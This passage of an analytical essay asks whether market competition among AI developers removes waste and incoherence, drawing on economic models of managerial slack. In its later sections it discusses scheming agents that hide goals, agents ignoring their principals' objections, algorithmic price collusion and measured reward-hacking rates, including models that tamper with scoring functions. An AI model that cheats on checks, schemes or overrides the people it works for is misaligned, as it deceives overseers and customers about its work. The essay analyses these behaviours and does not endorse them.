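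| Slack per unit (s) | Price | Wasteful firm's sales | Wasteful firm's profit | Efficient firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $46.67 | 26.7 | $711 | $711 |
| $10 | $50.00 | 20.0 | $400 | $900 |
| $20 | $53.33 | 13.3 | $178 | $1,111 |
| $40 | $60.00 | 0 | $0 | $1,600 |

With $10 of slack, the wasteful firm spends half as much again on each unit as its rival and still makes $400.

If both firms waste $20 a unit, both survive under either kind of competition. If they compete on quantity, each sells 20 units at $60 and makes a $400 profit. If they compete on price, both charge $40 and make no profit, but neither can undercut the other without losing money.

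The efficient firm also gains some room for waste. If the two firms compete on price and the rival has $10 of slack per unit, the efficient firm can charge almost $30, sell 70 units and make nearly $700. It could then waste nearly $10 a unit itself without losing any customers. A company that is far ahead may therefore be best able to tolerate internal disagreement.

If all firms become more capable, there is still room for slack. When firms compete on quantity, the wasteful firm survives as long as its unit cost is below the midpoint between its rival's cost and $100, the most any customer would pay. With the rival at $20, the limit is $60, three times the rival's cost. If better technology cuts the rival's cost to $2, the limit is $51, more than 25 times as much.

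The market for AI models has features of both quantity and price competition. A developer without enough chips to serve every customer leaves some of them for a more expensive rival, as in quantity competition. Models also differ, so customers don't always pick the cheapest. For example, customers could buy either Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon, though Claude Fable 5.2 cost more than twice as much per task on a coding index where the two scored almost the same. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so several companies can offer the same one, and customers then have little reason to choose on anything but price. That would force hosting companies to cut waste, but it wouldn't change the model's habits, because every host runs the same weights.

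### Do managers waste less when they have rivals?

The example treats s as fixed, but owners and managers can partly decide how much waste to tolerate. *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) uses a formal model to explain why competition might make managers less wasteful. Hart assumed that part of any change in costs affects all firms together, as when an input gets cheaper.

Suppose a manager sells 10 units at $30 each, and each costs $20 to make. The owners can't observe the cost and are satisfied with a profit of $100. If the unit cost falls to $15 at this firm alone, the manager can spend $50 on perks and still report $100. If it falls at every firm, profit-maximizing rivals expand, and the price might drop to $26. The manager could then spend only $10 on perks.

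AI developers face many of the same costs, since they buy similar chips and read much of the same research, so Hart's mechanism could apply to them. But the mechanism requires some rivals to maximize profit. If every developer were content with a comfortable result, nobody would expand and the price wouldn't fall.

Hart assumed that managers have no use for income above a certain level. In *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, Scharfstein (1988) assumed instead that they always want more, and found that competition can then make managerial slack worse. He took the reversal as a sign that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives. These models are even harder to apply to an AI agent in a manager's job, because nobody knows what such an agent wants.

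*Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (Klaus Schmidt, 1997) describes two opposing effects of competition on managers' effort. More competition makes a badly run firm more likely to fail, which gives its managers a reason to work harder. It also lowers profits, so the owners may gain too little from extra effort to pay managers for it. In one of Schmidt's examples, effort rises as the first few rivals enter a monopolist's market, then falls once competition becomes too intense.

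Quantity competition illustrates the second effect. Suppose every firm in the market above has a unit cost of $20, and one of them finds a way to save $1 a unit. Its profit would rise by about $40 if it were a monopolist, $36 if it had one rival, about $23 with four rivals and about $14 with nine, because a firm with more rivals sells fewer units. If getting rid of the waste costs $20, a firm with four rivals will do it but a firm with nine won't.

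Hidden information complicates this further. *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (Farrell 2001, dating from 1983) gives a numerical example in which a monopoly wastes a lot because its owners have no other top manager to compare theirs with, and so can't hold a tournament. But *Competition, Managerial Slack, and Corporate Governance* describes a case where competition increases slack, because it makes it harder to tell from a firm's results what its manager did, and so more expensive to get managers to work.

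An AI developer can hold a tournament without rivals by giving a hundred copies of an agent the same job. The developer can also read a complete record of what each copy did, which no employer can do with a manager. However, the copies probably share most of their wasteful habits, so the winner may only have been lucky. A different model, usually a competitor's, would be a better comparison.

Theory points both ways, but there is evidence from the ready-mixed concrete industry. Concrete has to reach the customer before it hardens, so each plant competes only with others nearby, and economists can compare many small markets. Plants in more competitive markets tend to be more productive. In *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) asked whether this is because unproductive plants close or because plants improve when they have rivals. Backus found no sign that competition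 closed more of the weak plants or moved more business to the strong ones. Instead, plants seemed to become more productive in response to competition.

Concrete production is very different from AI, but the result matters for the argument from firms. If competition mostly works by making existing firms less wasteful, slack can shrink without the incoherent firms disappearing.

### One accurate rival

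Slack can also let a firm survive with bad judgment. Leoni's *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (2008) models a producer that orders its inputs before it knows the conditions it will face, as an ice-cream maker might order cream before knowing the weather. If its beliefs are wrong, it orders too much for weather that rarely comes and too little for weather that often does. Worse beliefs mean lower profit, but a monopolist's long-run profit stays above zero unless its beliefs are extremely erratic. Friedman's claim that firms have to behave like well-informed maximizers to survive therefore fails under monopoly.

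The result changes when other firms enter and compete on quantity. If one of them learns to predict accurately and the original firm doesn't, the original firm's profit falls to zero with probability 1, and its market power passes to whichever firm predicts best. In the two-firm example, a moderately wasteful firm could survive indefinitely under quantity competition. Leoni's inaccurate firm can't, because firms in that model pay for their next inputs out of what they have just earned. The inaccurate firm keeps investing too little for the most likely conditions, so its losses build up.

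If developers compete in roughly this way, a single very good AI system might end everyone else's slack, at least where better predictions lead to better investments. In Leoni's simplified setup, however, all the entrants arrive at the start, none can leave, and the firms differ only in their beliefs. Accuracy also doesn't require a single goal. Leitax's forecasts became much more accurate while its departments kept their separate agendas.

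### Why AI competition might leave no slack

One critic of Sohl-Dickstein's survey suggested that general competence is intelligence multiplied by coherence, much as Sohl-Dickstein had suggested for effective ability. Training optimizes for this product, so a less coherent AI should struggle against more coherent ones in the marketplace, and possibly in training.

This is a good argument if the competing systems are equally intelligent, but a less coherent system can still win if it is more intelligent. Buyers pay for the result, so a developer that finds it cheaper to add intelligence than coherence will add intelligence. The same critic expects AI systems to be about as incoherent as people, at least at first.

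In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that long-run competition could eliminate things like humor, art and play, which take a lot of people's time and money but may not help them compete. Suppose two populations start at equal size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other keeps its pleasures and grows by 9 percent. The first would be about two and a half times as large after a century and nearly a hundred times as large after five centuries. This difference in growth hardly matters in one lifetime, but it could matter a great deal among AI systems that grow or copy themselves faster.

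Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks this could happen soon after AI systems become autonomous. Companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones, and a new generation of AI might eventually take minutes to produce. Hendrycks expects selection to remove scruples along with waste. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable. Courts and customers can make crime unprofitable only when they detect it.

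Hendrycks also uses web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer, because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. It became slow and insecure, people left, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Market power kept a poor product going for many years but not indefinitely. Yet Microsoft only needed a better browser to make the switch and didn't have to become a more unified company.

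Competition might also remove the people whose separate goals divide a firm. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. Each time an algorithm or a robot replaces one of them, the company becomes more profitable and loses a goal other than profit. If an algorithm-run fund then buys the shares, profit may be the company's only remaining goal.

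The blog presents this scenario as speculative and unlikely. The argument also assumes that each replacement does what the company bought it to do, but the consultancy of AI agents that Shen and colleagues tested ignored its members' objections without anyone asking it to. The essay includes an example of automation going wrong, in which two pricing programs each followed a simple rule about the other's price. Neither had any human distractions, but together they raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million, which no customer would pay.

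Finally, a capable agent might find and repair its own waste. Suppose a coding agent runs a 10-minute set of tests after every small edit when a five-second test would be enough. It could read the record of its work, notice the delay and change its instructions. Companies are slow to make such repairs because people defend their budgets and habits, which an agent may not do. But if reviewing the record uses 100,000 tokens and the change saves 1,000 tokens per job, the repair saves tokens overall only after 100 similar jobs.

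### What could protect slack

Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can attempt it. This protects those companies from new rivals but not from each other. Slack would remain only if they had some reason not to compete as hard as they could.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* describes one way this could happen. In its formal model, every firm in an industry lets an AI agent choose its business model from a very large catalog. Each agent predicts how the options will perform, picks one, and learns from the outcome. The agents can plan far ahead and process huge amounts of data, and each tries to maximize its own firm's market value.

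The industry ends up in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent predicts what happens to it almost perfectly and makes the best choice it can given its predictions, but it learns only about options it has tried. Suppose an agent earns $8 million a year by selling software licenses and believes that subscriptions would earn $5 million, when in fact they would earn $12 million. If trying subscriptions seems too costly, it will never discover its mistake. Profits can stay high for a long time while better strategies go unused. A manager could add a new idea to the catalog and restart the search, but has little reason to take the risk when profits are good.

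The model is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on agents that learn only from their own choices. A real developer might learn from its competitors' successes or run cheap trials. Still, every agent in the model has a unified objective, and each can still miss out on $4 million a year or more. So firms made entirely of single-minded maximizers could leave each other slack.

Agents might also learn not to undercut each other. In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and punished rivals that cut them, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. If the two firms in the earlier example had equal costs of $20 and split the monopoly output, each would sell 20 units at $60 and make $800. Either could waste up to $40 a unit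 before it made a loss, whereas under price competition any waste would cause a loss. Firms in such an arrangement are strongly tempted to break it, though, and competition authorities may stop it.

Even without collusion, growing ability creates new waste. Suppose an agent fails at a tenth of its jobs, so a tenth of its work is useless. After an upgrade it almost never fails at jobs of that kind, and its customers start giving it much harder ones. It fails at half of these, so half of its work is now useless, though it is a better agent than before. A rival can take its customers only by doing the harder jobs with less waste, so the waste lasts as long as those jobs are near the limit of what anyone can do.

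Some slack is useful, so even a very capable rival has a reason to keep it. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms with a reserve of capital last longer, and an AI model with spare capacity can handle a sudden rush of users. Slack also allows changes that make things worse before they make them better, such as adding a planner to an agent that works by habit. A developer that needs the best model on the market every month can't sell one whose half-developed planner interferes with its habits. A developer with a comfortable lead or a lot of money could keep that model in the laboratory until the planner is finished.

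In this case, slack makes a more unified agent possible, and fierce competition would keep developers selling the patchwork one. It is unclear how often this happens, since developers can sometimes test new designs on small models, where a bad intermediate stage costs little.

### Lean patchworks

Removing slack from a firm often forces its members to settle their differences, because the firm can no longer fund incompatible plans. A single network has no departments to fund. If it wastes effort, the cause may be an inefficient learned behavior rather than conflicting goals, and correcting that behavior would not change how many goals the network has.

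A patchwork agent can be cheaper to run than one that reasons everything out from a single goal. Suppose a job has 50 steps. An agent that works out every step from its overall goal uses 2,000 tokens per step, or 100,000 in total. An agent that handles 48 steps by habit, at 100 tokens each, and plans only the other two uses 4,800 + 4,000 = 8,800 tokens. If both do the job equally well, price competition strongly favors the second agent. Its advantage would shrink or disappear on jobs where few habits apply.

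Bostrom's essay also raises the possibility that competing minds might stop being complete minds. Someone who could hire an excellent arithmetic module whenever they needed one would have no reason to keep the ability to do arithmetic. Carried far enough, this would produce an economy of specialized parts with no person-like agents in it. Hendrycks likewise expects AI systems to vary and specialize, because different users need different things and a group of specialists can do better than a group of generalists. He also says that an AI system can behave as though it were trying to spread without intending to, as a liver fluke does when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat the ant. Intense selection for survival could then produce a system with effective survival habits but no plan to survive.

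Strict competition would also make it harder for an agent to keep hidden goals. A scheming agent has to spend some effort checking whether its opportunity has come, which does nothing for the customer. If this adds 1 percent to the cost of each job, price competition with an otherwise identical agent would eliminate the scheming one. But job costs vary for many other reasons. If they typically vary by 20 percent, a buyer would have to run several thousand jobs on each agent to be reasonably sure of a 1 percent difference, and few customers will do this. Hendrycks also points out that a product may sell well because it appears useful even if it isn't, so some kinds of deception could be profitable.

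### Models that cheat and still sell

In early December 2026, customers could see how much the models on sale differ in one kind of bad behavior. Gray Swan, an AI-security startup, had built a public tracker of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results, which cover 25 scenarios:

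| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The tracker was new, so most buyers had not been able to compare AI models in this way. The worst of these models may therefore have kept customers they would have lost if competition left no room for faults. Hidden information helps protect slack, and the tracker reveals some of that information. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top".

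Cheating also differs from waste, because a model that fakes a result may use less computation than one that does the work. A customer who checks only the price and the score could therefore prefer the model that cheats. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the task. If so, competition between models may have little to do with why they cheat.

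The rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that tempted them to skip verification steps or tamper with the functions that scored them. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and differed sharply by post-training style. These were mostly different models, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* notes that rankings within Gray Swan's tracker also change from test to test. Google's Gemini 4 models best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing, with attackers succeeding about 2 percent of the time.

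A cheating rate also doesn't measure how many goals a model has. Gemini 3.8 Flash might cheat because it pursues high scores by any means, which would make it fairly single-minded, or because it has picked up a few bad habits that the scenarios trigger. A tester could tell these apart by closing the shortcut the model usually takes. A model with a few bad habits would probably go back to doing the task, while one that pursued only high scores would look for another way to cheat.
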